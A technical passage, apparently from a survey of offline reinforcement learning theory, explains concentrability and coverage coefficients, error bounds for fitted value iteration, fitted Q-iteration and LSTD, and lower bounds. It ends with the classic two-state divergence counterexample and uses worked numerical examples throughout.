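The product P_K P_K₋₁ … Pₖ₊₁ describes following the last greedy policy for one step, then the one before it, and so on back through the rounds. Nobody acts this way, but the proof depends on how large the regression errors are at the states this sequence of policies would reach. The regression controls the average size of these errors only under μ, the distribution of the data.

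Let ρ be the distribution of starting states. The m-step concentrability c(m) is the largest ratio between the probability of being in a state m steps after starting from ρ and the probability of that state under the data distribution μ, taken over all states and all sequences of m policies. For continuous states, the ratio uses densities instead of probabilities. If c(m) is 5, the average squared error over the states reached after m steps is at most five times the average under μ, so the root mean squared error is at most √5 times as large.

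Munos and Szepesvári work with two coefficients. The one-step form is

C_μ = max P(s′|s,a)/μ(s′),

where the maximum runs over all states, actions and next states. No c(m) can exceed it, because the last of the m steps alone limits how concentrated the distribution can be. For the engine with equally frequent states, C_μ is 2. If 90% of the data show low mileage, it is 10, because keeping a high-mileage engine leads to high mileage for certain.

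The discounted-average form is weaker:

C_ρ,μ = (1−γ)² Σ m γ^(m−1) c(m),

with m running from 1. The weights add up to 1, so this is a weighted average of the c(m). The factor m appears because an error can travel m steps in up to m ways, with some of the steps in the remaining rounds of FVI and the rest in the run of the final policy. For γ = 0.9, the average m under these weights is 19.

The distinction matters when transitions are deterministic. Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, the data and starting states are uniform, and every action multiplies the state by 0.95. The next state is certain, so C_μ is infinite. But after m steps the states are spread evenly between 0 and 0.95ᵐ, so c(m) is 0.95^(−m) and the discounted average C_ρ,μ is 3.8 for γ = 0.9. If every action instead multiplies the state by 0.9 or less, c(m) grows at least as fast as γᵐ shrinks, and C_ρ,μ is infinite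 too. Munos and Szepesvári interpret a finite C_ρ,μ as a weak stability condition on the system.

Chen and Jiang define C more simply for action values, as the largest ratio between the probability of a state-action pair at any time, under any policy, and its probability in the data. Even with uniform data, this C can be as large as the number of state-action pairs. If each observation is an image generated by one of a few hidden states, however, they prove that some data distribution has a C no larger than the number of hidden states times the number of actions, though a given log may not have that distribution. For a robot that sees camera images of a maze with 50 cells and has four actions, this bound is 200, however many different images there are.

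All these coefficients compare states or state-action pairs, which is much less demanding than comparing whole sequences of actions. Jiang and Xie give an example with one state and two actions, where the logged policy chooses at random. Importance sampling, which reweights whole trajectories to match another policy, needs weights of up to 2ᴴ over H steps, or about a million for 20 steps, while the concentrability coefficient is 2 for any H.

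### The bound of Munos and Szepesvári

Write b for the inherent Bellman error in the data-weighted norm and C for C_ρ,μ. Their Theorem 2 guarantees that, with enough rounds and samples, the final policy satisfies

‖V* − Vπ_K‖₂,ρ ≤ 2γ/(1−γ)² · √C · b + ε

with probability at least 1 − δ, for any chosen ε and δ. The required K grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, and the required n and M grow polynomially in it. If the one-step coefficient C_μ is finite, it can replace C, and the guarantee then holds at every starting state. The regressions still control only average errors, but a single random transition spreads those errors out enough.

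For a class with pseudo-dimension d, they also give the bound in a form that shows what ε consists of:

loss ≤ 2γ/(1−γ)² · √C · b + O(γᴷVmax) + O( (d/n · log(nK/δ))^(1/4) + (1/M · log(n|A|K/δ))^(1/2) ).

The first term comes from approximation error and the second from stopping after K rounds. The third is sample error from the n states, and the fourth comes from the M simulated next states per action, including the upward bias of the maximum. The logarithms contain a factor of K because all K regressions have to succeed, so the proof allows each a failure probability of only δ/K.

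The sample error is also multiplied by 2γ√C/(1−γ)², which the O-notation hides. In the proof, the sample error of each round must stay below ε(1−γ)²/(4γ√C). For γ = 0.9 and C = 5, a final sample error of 1 requires the error in each round to stay below about 0.0012. With Vmax = 10, the single-round condition from Lemma 1 then requires more than 10²¹ states.

Choosing the greedy action from state values requires the expected value of the next state under each action. Munos and Szepesvári show that one can estimate these values by simulating each action repeatedly at the current state, but the multiplier on the approximation error is then at most 4γ√C/(1−γ)², twice as large as before.

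### A faster rate for fitted Q-iteration

Chen and Jiang analyse FQI on a fixed batch of n independent records with a finite, Bellman complete class. Their Theorem 2 states that after many rounds the policy loses at most εVmax, with probability at least 1 − δ, if n is of order

C · ln(|F|/δ) / (ε²(1−γ)⁴).

The sample error thus falls as n^(−1/2) instead of n^(−1/4). Their proof also makes it easier to see why the coverage coefficient appears only once, although an error passes through many rounds:

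1. At each step, the greedy policy loses at most the error of f_K at the best action plus its error at the chosen action. Summed over the discounted future, this gives a loss of at most 2/(1−γ) times the error of f_K, measured at state-action pairs that some policy reaches.
2. That error is at most the latest regression error plus γ times the error of the previous estimate, measured one step further on.
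3. The pairs one step further on are again pairs that some policy reaches, so step 2 applies again, round after round.
4. Each regression error is at most √C times its size in the data. This conversion takes place once per error, so C never compounds.

The errors add up to a second factor of 1/(1−γ), and squaring the two factors puts (1−γ)⁴ in the denominator of the sample size. The loss here is a fraction of Vmax, which grows with the horizon. For a fixed absolute loss and a fixed largest reward, n therefore grows as 1/(1−γ)⁶, so moving from γ = 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by a million. The later discussion of lower bounds covers how much of this dependence on the horizon and on coverage is necessary.

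Their Theorem 11 drops exact completeness. Constants and the unfinished iteration aside, the loss is then at most

√C/(1−γ)² · [ b + Vmax√(ln(|F|/δ)/n) ]

plus a term that falls only as n^(−1/4). This slow term is the geometric mean of the other two, so it never exceeds the larger of them and disappears when b is zero. Chen and Jiang state the theorem with the squared norm, which is b² in the notation used here.

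A linear class is infinite, but a finite grid of functions can replace it. For a d-dimensional linear class with values up to Vmax, (1 + 2/η)ᵈ functions are enough to approximate every function in the class to within ηVmax at every state. Then ln|F| becomes d·ln(1 + 2/η), which is about 198 for 20 features and η = 0.0001. Rounding to the grid breaks exact completeness, but for Vmax = 10 it adds only about 0.001 to b, and Theorem 11 still applies with this larger b.

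### A worked example

Suppose γ = 0.9, C = 5, Vmax = 10 and d = 20, and the inherent Bellman error is 0.01, a thousandth of Vmax. If we drop constants and logarithms, the sample error of one round is Vmax√(d/n). Both errors are multiplied by 180 × √5, or about 402.

| Records n | Part from approximation error | Part from sample error | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 4.0 | 40 | 44 |
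| 2 million | 4.0 | 13 | 17 |
| 20 million | 4.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 200 million | 4.0 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| 2 billion | 4.0 | 0.4 | 4.4 |

The two parts of the bound are equal at n = d(Vmax/0.01)², which is 20 million records. Beyond that point, more data help little. A hundred times as many records reduce the bound from 8.0 to 4.4, and no amount reduces it below 4.0. With fewer than about 1.3 million records, the bound is uninformative because it exceeds 2Vmax = 20, the most that any policy can lose. Lowering this minimum of 4.0 to 0.1 would require features with an inherent Bellman error of 0.00025, and the two parts would then be equal at about 32 billion records.

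A floor of 4.0 from an error of 0.01 mostly reflects worst-case assumptions. For the loss to be this large, every regression would have to make the largest possible error, and the errors would have to fall on the states that the data cover worst and have opposite signs along the paths of the best policy and the learned one. With b = 0.63 and C = 2, the floor for the engine's proportional class is about 160, although FVI reaches V* with that class given unlimited data.

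The bound also does not depend on the margins between action values. If the estimated action values for the engine are all within 0.11 of the true ones, the greedy policy is still optimal and the loss is zero. The general inequality bounds the loss by 2/(1−γ) times the error, which is 2.2 here.

The multiplier cancels when computing the crossover sample size, so looseness in the horizon and coverage factors does not affect the result. The assumed noise size and the rate do affect it. The calculation uses Vmax = 10 as the noise scale. If the targets have a standard deviation of 1, the exact formula for linear regression at fixed inputs puts the crossover at 200,000 records. With the n^(−1/4) rate of Munos and Szepesvári and a noise scale of 10, it would be 2 × 10¹³ records. Jiang and Xie warn against treating everything except the accuracy as a constant in reinforcement learning, and their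 warning applies to crossover points too, since these vary so widely with the assumptions.

### Letting the features grow with the data

With a fixed function class, more data cannot reduce the bound below its approximation error term. A method is consistent if its loss goes to zero as the amount of data grows, which requires the class to grow too. This is difficult for FVI because a larger class can have a larger inherent Bellman error.

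Munos and Szepesvári avoid the problem for smooth MDPs. If rewards and transition probabilities change at a limited rate as the state changes, then so does TV for any function V bounded by Vmax, however irregular, because averaging over next states smooths out V. All targets therefore lie in one fixed set of smooth functions. If a sequence of classes can approximate every function in this set, as polynomials of increasing degree can, its inherent Bellman error goes to zero. The argument fails for unbounded functions, so fitted values must be cut off at ±Vmax. The number of features must also grow more slowly than n for the sample error to vanish too.

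The number of features and records needed grows quickly with the dimension of the state. Suppose the state consists of q numbers between 0 and 1, the targets change by at most 1 per unit of distance, and there is one feature for each cell of a grid. Up to constants, an approximation error of 0.01 requires 100 cells per dimension, so d is 100 for q = 1 and 10¹² for q = 6. With Vmax = 10, reducing the sample error to 0.01 takes 10⁸ records for q = 1 and 10¹⁸ for q = 6. Halving both errors multiplies n by 2^(q+2), which is 8 for q = 1 and 256 for q = 6.

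No choice of features can remove this growth for all smooth problems. Munos and Szepesvári cite a 1989 result by Chow and Tsitsiklis that any algorithm guaranteeing an error of ε in the optimal value function needs at least of order ε^(−q) queries on some smooth MDP. Avoiding this growth requires more structure, such as extreme smoothness or only a few relevant state variables. Kearns, Mansour and Ng proposed a different approach in 1999, which is to simulate a tree of possible futures from the current state instead of learning a value function. The amount of simulation needed does not depend on q, but it grows exponentially with the horizon.

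### Average rewards

All the bounds so far rely on the discount to make old errors fade. When the goal is the average reward per step, there is no discount, so the Bellman operator is no longer a contraction. *Finite-Time Bounds for Average-Reward Fitted Q-Iteration* replaces the contraction with an anchor, the starting function Q₀. After the regression in round k, the algorithm mixes the result with Q₀, giving weight k/(k+2) to the result and the rest to Q₀. If Q₀ is zero, this shrinks the fitted function slightly.

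With one-step errors of at most ε in the data-weighted norm, the loss in average reward after K rounds is at most

√C · [ 8/(K+2) · ‖Q* − Q₀‖ + (2K/3) · ε ].

The starting error now falls as 1/K instead of geometrically, and the regression error grows in proportion to K. Too many rounds therefore make the guarantee worse, which does not happen with a discount. If C = 5, the starting function is off by 10 and ε is 0.0001, the bound is 0.33 per step after 1,000 rounds and 1.5 after 10,000.

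To reach a loss of ε, K must be of order 1/ε, so each regression may err by only about ε². At the usual n^(−1/2) rate, this requires on the order of ε^(−4) records. The basic version of the algorithm needs on the order of ε^(−6), because without a discount the fitted values can grow with every round, and the noise grows with them. Subtracting the midpoint between the largest and smallest fitted values after each regression keeps the values bounded without changing the greedy policy, and reduces the requirement to ε^(−4). With a single long trajectory instead of independent records, the basic version needs on the order of ε^(−12) and the version with subtraction ε^(−8). Without completeness, there is again a floor, with a multiplier that contains K.

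### Actions that are functions

In some problems a single action is a whole function, such as the intensity map of a radiation treatment or the path of a robot arm. Lin, Miao and Zhang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are Functions*, bound the loss of FQI in this setting by four terms:

a + constant × [ (γC_B)ᴷ + ε_Q + ε_π ].

Here a is the value lost by considering only policies whose actions are sufficiently smooth, and (γC_B)ᴷ is the error left by stopping after K iterations. The term ε_Q is the error of the fitted action values and includes both approximation error and sample error. The term ε_π arises because the algorithm cannot search exactly for the best function at every state, whereas FQI with only a few actions can compare their values.

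The usual concentrability coefficient helps little here because random functions have no ordinary probability density and a policy may choose actions unlike any in the data. Lin and colleagues instead require that if the fitted values have a small error on the logged actions, they also have a small error on the actions that smooth policies choose. The second error may be as large as the first raised to a power ϑ, where ϑ is at most 1. In a two-state example, ϑ is 8/9 and the loss falls as n^(−2/9), even though every action chosen by the policies considered lies some distance from all logged actions. At that rate, halving the loss takes about 23 times as much data, compared with four times at the n^(−1/2) rate.

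Their bound also requires γC_B < 1, where C_B limits how much one transition can amplify an error in the norm used. Coverage compounds from round to round in this analysis, unlike in Chen and Jiang's proof. If the class contains two functions that differ by a constant, C_B is at least 1, because averaging over next states leaves a constant unchanged. For γ = 0.9, C_B must then lie between 1 and about 1.11. A one-step concentrability coefficient of 5 for the states guarantees only that C_B is at most √5, or about 2.2, which doesn't ensure that γC_B < 1. Lin and colleagues also prove a version for any finite C_B and a fixed number of rounds, but when γC_B > 1, it doesn't rule out errors growing with the number of rounds.

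## Proofs for policy evaluation: error measured against the best linear fit

The inherent Bellman error in the bounds for FVI is a worst case over every function in the class. When the task is only to evaluate a fixed policy π, one can instead ask how far the estimate is from Vπ compared with the best linear fit to Vπ. Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári (2023), in *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation*, write such bounds as

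‖V̂ − Vπ‖ ≤ α · min ‖f − Vπ‖ + sample error,

where the minimum runs over f in F. The number α is the approximation factor. In ordinary least squares with unlimited data it is 1. In policy evaluation it is usually larger, because the targets contain the estimate's own values at the next states.

The two measures can differ substantially, as the engine example shows. Let π be the best policy, which keeps a low-mileage engine and replaces a high-mileage one, and give the two states equal weight. The proportional class contains Vπ, so the distance to the best fit is zero, and a bound of the new form has no approximation error as long as α is finite. The inherent Bellman error of this class for π is 0.72 if values lie between 0 and 10. Amortila and colleagues point out that, in general, a small value of one measure in the data-weighted norm does not imply a small value of the other.

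### LSTD as one linear equation

Most bounds of this form concern least-squares temporal difference (LSTD), which Bradtke and Barto introduced in 1996. For an estimate f(s) = φ(s)·θ, LSTD looks at the one-step error r + γf(s′) − f(s) and requires its product with each feature φ(s) to average zero over the data. This gives d equations for the d weights:

Aθ = b, with A = E[φ(s)(φ(s) − γφ(s′))ᵀ] and b = E[φ(s) r].

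With a finite batch, LSTD replaces the expectations with averages over the records. Unlike a direct search for the function that best agrees with its own targets, LSTD needs only one next state per record, because the random part of the one-step error still averages to zero after multiplication by φ(s). Econometricians would call φ(s) an instrument here.

The LSTD solution equals the projection of its own Bellman image, V̂ = ΠTπV̂, where Π is the least-squares projection onto the class under the data distribution μ. FQE with the same features applies ΠTπ repeatedly. If it converges with unlimited data, it converges to the LSTD solution, so LSTD's approximation factor then applies to FQE too. For the engine's constant class with equal weights, each round of fitted evaluation turns an estimate c into 0.25 + 0.9c, and LSTD solves 0.1θ = 0.25. Both methods arrive at 2.5, while the best constant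 fit to Vπ is 4.83.

### The classical factor for on-policy data

The result is much better if the data come from running π itself for a long time. This policy replaces the engine every third period on average, so two thirds of the states in the data have low mileage. The average reward is 0.5 instead of 0.25, and LSTD gives 5.0, which is the best constant fit under these weights.

Such data are called on-policy, and their distribution μ is stationary, meaning that if s follows μ, so does the next state s′. In 1997 Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that the approximation factor of LSTD is then at most 1/√(1−γ²). The proof uses only two facts. First, averaging over next states cannot increase the norm ‖·‖₂,μ when μ is stationary, so Tπ contracts by γ in this norm. Second, a projection cannot increase this norm.

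1. The misfit Vπ − ΠVπ is perpendicular to the class, and ΠVπ − V̂ lies inside it. By Pythagoras, ‖Vπ − V̂‖² = ‖Vπ − ΠVπ‖² + ‖ΠVπ − V̂‖².
2. Since Vπ = TπVπ and V̂ = ΠTπV̂, the last term is ‖ΠTπVπ − ΠTπV̂‖², which is at most γ²‖Vπ − V̂‖².
3. Therefore (1−γ²)‖Vπ − V̂‖² ≤ ‖Vπ − ΠVπ‖².

The factor is about 2.3 for γ = 0.9 and 7.1 for γ = 0.99. Using the triangle inequality instead of the Pythagorean theorem would give 1/(1−γ), which is 10 and 100 for the same values of γ.

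The factor exceeds 1 in an example with a single feature that equals 1 at low mileage and 0 at high mileage. The best fit assigns the correct 5.34 to a low-mileage engine, but LSTD assigns 1.82 because it treats every move to high mileage as a move to a state with value 0. LSTD's total error is 1.5 times that of the best fit.

A common variant, LSTD(λ), mixes one-step targets with longer observed sums of rewards. This replaces γ in the proof with γ(1−λ)/(1−γλ), so for γ = λ = 0.9 the factor drops from 2.3 to 1.14. At λ = 1 the method regresses on observed returns and the factor is 1. But long sums of rewards are noisier than one-step targets, so the sample error usually rises.

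With unlimited on-policy data and distinguishable states, a method can achieve a factor of 1 by estimating the value of every state. Mou, Pananjady and Wainwright showed in 2020 that LSTD has the optimal factor for smaller batches. According to Amortila and colleagues, this result requires n² + d to be at most of the order of the number of states. With a million states, it covers batches of up to about a thousand records.

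### A bound for one trajectory

The classical factor applies when data is unlimited. Lazaric, Ghavamzadeh and Munos (2012), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Least-Squares Policy Iteration*, add the sample error for a single trajectory of n states generated by π. They modify LSTD by setting the value after the last state to zero. This makes the Bellman operator on the trajectory a γ-contraction, so a solution exists even if some features are redundant in the sample.

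Let ‖·‖ₙ be the norm averaged over the states of the trajectory, and let L bound the absolute value of every feature. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖Vπ − V̂‖ₙ ≤ 1/√(1−γ²) · min ‖f − Vπ‖ₙ + γVmaxL/(1−γ) · √(d/νₙ) · ( √(8 log(2d/δ)/n) + 1/n ).

Here νₙ is the smallest positive eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ over the trajectory. It is small if the sample barely varies in some feature direction. The approximation error is multiplied by the same factor as before, and the sample error falls as n^(−1/2).

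The Pythagorean argument still applies, with one extra term for the noise in the observed transitions. At each step, the noise is the difference between the value of the actual next state and its expectation. This difference averages to zero whatever happened before, so the errors largely cancel even though the states depend on one another. The theorem therefore does not require the process to return to the same states. Lazaric and colleagues give the example of a state on a line that always moves to the right. No region yields repeated observations, but if the features can express Vπ and vary enough along the path, LSTD still learns the values at the visited states at the usual rate.

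The constants are large, as in the bounds for FVI. Suppose each of 20 features marks one of 20 equally frequent groups of states. Then νₙ is about 0.05, and √(d/νₙ) is 20. For γ = 0.9, Vmax = 10 and δ = 0.05, the sample term is 29 with 200,000 states and 2.9 with 20 million. A bound of 29 is uninformative because no value exceeds 10. In this example the sample term grows in proportion to d instead of √d, because νₙ shrinks as d grows. The bound for ordinary regression at fixed inputs contains no such eigenvalue, and Lazaric and colleagues leave open whether a bound for trajectories needs one.

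If we also assume that the process has a stationary distribution and that its dependence on past states fades quickly enough, a similar bound holds for predictions at new states, with error measured under that distribution. The squared sample error then falls as 1/n, compared with 1/√n in the earlier analysis by Antos and colleagues, and the bound uses the distance to the best fit instead of the inherent Bellman error. *Rate of Convergence and Error Bounds for LSTD(λ)* (Tagorti and Scherrer, 2014) extends the bound to other values of λ and slightly improves it for the original method.

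These advantages depend on having on-policy data. Least-squares policy iteration alternates LSTD with greedy improvement, so it must evaluate a new policy in every round. To bound the resulting loss, Lazaric and colleagues need assumptions about the stationary distributions of all policies that are greedy for some function in the class. These assumptions seem unavoidable to them if each round uses an on-policy method.

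### Off-policy data and two causes of a large factor

A fixed log rarely has the stationary distribution of the policy under evaluation. The Bellman operator may then fail to contract in the data-weighted norm, and the Pythagorean proof breaks down. Amortila and colleagues replace it with an exact formula that holds for any data distribution, as long as A is invertible. Let θ′ be the weights of the best fit and e = Vπ − ΠVπ the misfit. With unlimited data, the LSTD weights θ̂ satisfy

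θ′ − θ̂ = γA⁻¹ E[φ(s) e(s′)].

We derive it by substituting Vπ(s) = φ(s)·θ′ + e(s) into the Bellman equation, multiplying by φ(s), and averaging over the data. The e(s) term vanishes because the misfit e is perpendicular to the features under μ, but the e(s′) term remains because the next states may have a different distribution, under which the misfit need not average out.

For the constant class with equal weights, the misfit is 0.52 at low mileage and −0.52 at high mileage, which averages to zero over the current states. But three quarters of the next states have low mileage, so the misfit averages 0.26 over them. Multiplying by 0.9 and dividing by A = 0.1 gives 2.33, the gap between 4.83 and 2.5. The approximation factor is 4.6. With on-policy data, the next states have the same distribution as the current ones, so the misfit averages zero over both and LSTD finds the best constant.

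From this formula follows a bound with two quantities:

α ≤ √(1 + (γκ/τ)²).

The first quantity, κ = ‖ΠP‖, is the largest factor by which a function's data-weighted norm can grow after averaging over next states (P) and projecting onto the features (Π). It is large if the data contain transitions into states that are rare in the data, because a large error at those states hardly affects the norm. But averaging over similar features can cancel such errors, so κ can be finite even when some next states never appear as starting points in the data.

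The second quantity, τ, is the smallest singular value of Σ^(−1/2)AΣ^(−1/2), where Σ = E[φφᵀ]. This matrix is A after rescaling the features to be uncorrelated and of equal size under μ. When τ is small, the rescaled matrix shrinks vectors in some direction almost to zero, so solving Aθ = b magnifies any error in that direction.

In the constant example, κ = 1.12 and τ = 0.1, so the bound is 10.1, while the actual factor is 4.6. For on-policy data, κ is at most 1 and τ is at least 1−γ, so the bound is at most 9.1 when γ = 0.9. The classical argument gives a better bound of 2.3 in that case.

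### Lower bounds that match LSTD

Amortila and colleagues show that, for most kinds of data, no method can avoid a large factor, so the problem is not specific to LSTD. Their proofs construct problems that no method can tell apart. The simplest construction assumes aliasing, where the learner observes only the features of each state.

Take two states with the same feature, equal to 1, and let the first state make up 99% of the data. In one process, the first state gives a reward of 1 and leads to the second, which gives a reward of 0 forever. The true values are 1 and 0, and the best constant fit is 0.99. In the other process, both states give a reward of 1 with probability 0.99 in every period. For γ = 0.9, both states have value 9.9, which a constant fits exactly. The learner receives the same data in both cases because the feature is always 1 and the reward is 1 in 99% of records.

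The best fit in the second process has no error, so any answer other than 9.9 has an infinite approximation factor there. But in the first process, an answer of 9.9 has 89.6 times the error of the best fit. The upper bound for LSTD is 90.0, so LSTD is nearly optimal here. In general, the two bounds for aliased data are within a factor of 2 of each other once κ exceeds √2.

Features that distinguish the states do not help if some states are missing from the data. Suppose the data contain only the first state, which has zero reward and always leads to a second state with an unknown reward between −1 and 1. If that reward repeats forever, the value of the first state lies anywhere between −9 and 9. A single feature can fit this value exactly, but it cannot be determined from any amount of data on the first state alone, and κ is infinite.

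A small τ can also make estimation impossible, even if κ is finite. Suppose there are five states, the data cover only three, and all observed rewards are zero. The unknown rewards at the other two states leave a plane of possible value functions, and the single feature spans a line inside that plane. The matrix A is zero. Every point on the line is the true value function for some choice of the hidden rewards, so the feature can represent each of these value functions exactly, but no method can tell from the data which one is right. If the line is tilted out of the plane, the angle between them limits the factor that any method can reach.

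The table gives the optimal factors for unlimited data. The symbol ≈ means that upper and lower bounds agree up to a constant over the range where the factors are large.

| States in the data | States visible beyond their features? | Data-weighted norm | Maximum norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some may be missing | Yes or no | ≈ √(1 + (γκ/τ)²) | ≈ 1 + (1+γ)/σ_min(A) |
| All | No | ≈ √(1 + (γκ/τ)²) | 2/(1−γ) |
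| All | Yes | 1 | 1 |

Here σ_min(A) is the smallest singular value of A without rescaling, and feature vectors have length at most 1. When error is measured in the maximum norm, κ does not appear, because a small misfit in that norm is also small at unseen states. LSTD achieves every factor marked ≈ in the table.

When the data include every state but show only its features, a different method achieves the factor 2/(1−γ), which is 20 for γ = 0.9. It treats each distinct feature vector as a state, estimates the rewards and transitions between these states, and solves the resulting small process. The factor stays finite even when A is singular and LSTD therefore breaks down. But the number of records must grow with the number of distinct feature vectors, so in a large problem the method loses most of the benefit of a linear class. The factor of 1 in the last row has a similar drawback, since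 achieving it requires learning the value of each state separately.

The lower bounds are worst cases over problems with the same κ and τ, or the same ratio of the two, so they do not imply that LSTD is the best method for every problem. If every function perpendicular to the features stays perpendicular to them after averaging over next states, the exact formula gives an error of zero and LSTD returns the best fit, as it did for the constant class with on-policy data.

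### One return or the whole function

Many applications need only the expected return of π from a given distribution of starting states, not its value at every state. This is an easier problem, and its sample error can be much smaller.

The difference appears in ordinary regression. Suppose that d = 20 features mark 20 equally frequent groups, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and there are n = 200,000 records. Each group has about 10,000 records, so its estimated mean is typically off by 0.01. The root mean squared error of the whole estimated function is also 0.01, or √(d/n). The average over all 20 groups is typically off by only 0.0022, or 1/√n, because the groups' independent errors largely cancel.

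In general, least squares spreads its error over d directions, and a single return depends on only one of them. If φ₀ is the average feature vector at the start, the estimated return is φ₀·θ̂, and its error grows with √(φ₀ᵀΣ⁻¹φ₀). This factor is larger when the data cover the direction φ₀ less well. It is 1 for the average over all groups and √20 for a start in one particular group. The number of features can therefore still affect the error through coverage, and the benefit of estimating only one return is largest when the starting features resemble the average features in the data.

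For policies that run over many steps, the relevant features also include those met later on. Let φπ be the average feature vector under the discounted occupancy of π, the distribution of states and actions that π visits, with later steps weighted less. The linear coverage measure is

C_lin = φπᵀ Σ⁻¹ φπ.

C_lin is less demanding than the concentrability coefficient because it only requires the average feature vector to lie in a direction that the data cover. Even with one feature per state, C_lin averages the ratios of occupancy to data probability over states, while the concentrability coefficient takes the largest ratio. For example, when the engine starts at low mileage and γ = 0.9, the best policy has a discounted occupancy of 69% low and 31% high mileage. If only 1% of the data show high mileage, the largest ratio is 31, but C_lin is 10.

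### Coverage without completeness

Guarantees based on C_lin usually assume Bellman completeness. Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, find a measure for LSTD that requires only realizability of Qπ. Their analysis uses action values and independent records. The proof starts from three observations.

1. The error in the return is φ₀·(θ* − θ̂), where θ* are the true weights. Since θ̂ solves the equation Âθ̂ = b̂ estimated from the batch, this error equals φ₀ᵀÂ⁻¹(Âθ* − b̂).
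2. The vector Âθ* − b̂ is the average of φ(s,a) times the noise Qπ(s,a) − r − γQπ(s′,a′). Given s and a, this noise has mean zero, as in ordinary regression.
3. After rescaling the features, the noise in any one direction chosen in advance is at most of order Vmax√(log(1/δ)/n). A bound for all directions at once replaces log(1/δ) by d + log(1/δ).

The direction in the first step depends on Â, which contains the random next states, so it is not chosen in advance. For large n, though, Â is close to A, and the direction is nearly fixed. Theorem 1 of the 2026 paper then gives, up to a constant and with probability at least 1 − δ,

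|error in the return| ≤ Vmax/(1−γ) · √(C_φ log(1/δ)/n) + a term that falls faster than n^(−1/2),

where C_φ = (1−γ)² φ₀ᵀA⁻¹ΣA⁻ᵀφ₀ is the feature-dynamics coverage. The main term does not contain d except through coverage. For a fixed largest reward and fixed C_φ, the required n grows as 1/(1−γ)⁴, compared with 1/(1−γ)⁶ in the bound for learning a good policy by FQI.

The theorem applies only if n exceeds a threshold of order

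((B² + σ_max(A))/σ_min(A))² · log(d/δ),

where B is the largest length of a feature vector and σ_max(A) the largest singular value of A. The faster-falling term also depends on d and on 1/σ_min(A). A nearly singular A can therefore delay the benefit of the d-free rate well beyond any realistic batch.

Amortila and colleagues also prove a version without the threshold or the extra term. It replaces C_φ with the same expression computed from the batch, and log(1/δ) with d + log(1/δ). With 20 features and δ = 0.05, the added d raises the required number of records about eightfold, but the bound holds for all starting distributions at once, and a practitioner can calculate its coverage measure before trusting an estimate. Both versions assume that the features have no misfit, which cannot be confirmed from the batch.

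Linear regression of the next feature vector on the current one gives a matrix B_π. Applying B_π repeatedly, starting from φ₀, produces a sequence of predicted feature vectors. If the discounted sum of these vectors converges, C_φ measures how well the data cover their discounted average, just as C_lin does for the true average φπ. Under completeness, the regression predicts the expected next features exactly, so the two measures are equal. Without completeness, small prediction errors can compound over repeated applications of B_π.

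The engine's proportional feature is realizable but not complete, so the two measures can differ. The table covers different shares of high-mileage engines in the data, with a low-mileage start and γ = 0.9. The approximation factor applies if a change in rewards moves Vπ slightly outside the class. The last column uses 1 for the unknown constant in the threshold and 0.05 for δ.

| High-mileage share | Approximation factor | Linear coverage | Feature-dynamics coverage | Threshold for n |
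|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (on-policy) | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 370 |
| 50% | 4.6 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 1,100 |
| 70% | 212 | 1.2 | 685 | 270,000 |
| 80% | 45 | 1.2 | 14 | 6,000 |

Linear coverage barely changes, but LSTD is close to failure when high-mileage records make up 70% of the data. At about 71%, both A and b are zero, so every weight solves the equation. Near that point, a misfit of 0.01 turns into an error of about 2, and the sample error is also many times larger than with on-policy data. The two parts of the error are less separate than in regression because the data distribution determines how strongly both are magnified. Raising the share beyond 71% gives the equation a unique solution again, so a more lopsided sample can produce a better estimate.

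### From the smallest singular value to feature-dynamics coverage

Earlier analyses of LSTD often measured coverage by 1/σ_min(A). This quantity depends on the scale of the features, so doubling every feature divides it by four even though the predictions do not change. It also does not account for where the policy starts, so a poorly covered direction increases it even if that direction has no effect on the return. C_φ corrects both problems in the main term of the bound.

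*A Sharp Characterization of Linear Estimators for Offline Policy Evaluation*, by Perdomo, Krishnamurthy, Bartlett and Kakade, had already removed the dependence on units. Its bound contains 1/τ, where τ is the same rescaled singular value that limits the approximation factor, and it covers several earlier conditions under which LSTD works, including on-policy sampling and completeness. Amortila and colleagues use this bound to derive one on a single return, and they prove that √C_φ is never larger than the corresponding coverage factor, (1−γ)√(φ₀ᵀΣ⁻¹φ₀)/τ.

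The gap can be arbitrarily large. Their example has two features. The data cover both equally well, but the transitions make A almost singular in the direction of the first, with τ = ε. The policy starts in the direction of the second, where A is not close to singular. For ε = 0.01, the older factor is 100 times larger than √C_φ. This advantage is specific to the chosen start, because an estimate of the whole function also has to be accurate in the first direction, where the small singular value still matters.

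The new measure also allows a weaker on-policy condition. Suppose the features include a constant and the predicted features grow by a factor of less than 1/γ per step. Then C_φ is at most 1 if the starting features, the features in the data and the next features under π all have the same average, even if their full distributions differ.

Duan, Jia and Wang obtained a related result for FQE in *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation* (2020). "Minimax-optimal" means that no method has a smaller worst-case error over the problems considered, up to constant or logarithmic factors. According to Amortila and colleagues, the main term of the FQE guarantee in linear MDPs likewise depends on coverage and not on d. The LSTD analysis extends this kind of guarantee to any MDP in which Qπ is linear in the features.

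That extension does not always apply to FQE. When 80% of the data is high-mileage, LSTD with the proportional feature recovers the true values given unlimited data. But each round of FQE multiplies the error in the weight by 1.03, so its estimates diverge from almost any starting point, even though the class contains the exact answer.

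## Counterexamples with unlimited data, and the remedy of reweighting the regression

An example even smaller than the engine shows why FQE can diverge although the class contains the exact answer. It also suggests a remedy, which is to reweight the records in the regression without changing the features or targets.

### Two states and one feature

The example comes from *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1996). It has two states and no choice of action. The first state leads to the second, which leads back to itself. Every reward is zero, so both true values are zero. The single feature equals 1 in the first state and 2 in the second. A weight of w gives the estimates w and 2w, so w = 0 gives the true values exactly.

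The next state is always the second one, so the target in both states is 2γw. If the two states count equally, the next weight w′ minimizes

(w′ − 2γw)² + (2w′ − 2γw)²,

which gives w′ = (6γ/5)w. For γ above 5/6 the multiplier exceeds 1, and the weight grows without limit from any starting point except zero. At γ = 0.9 the multiplier is 1.08, so a starting weight of 1 becomes 47 after 50 rounds and about 2,200 after 100.

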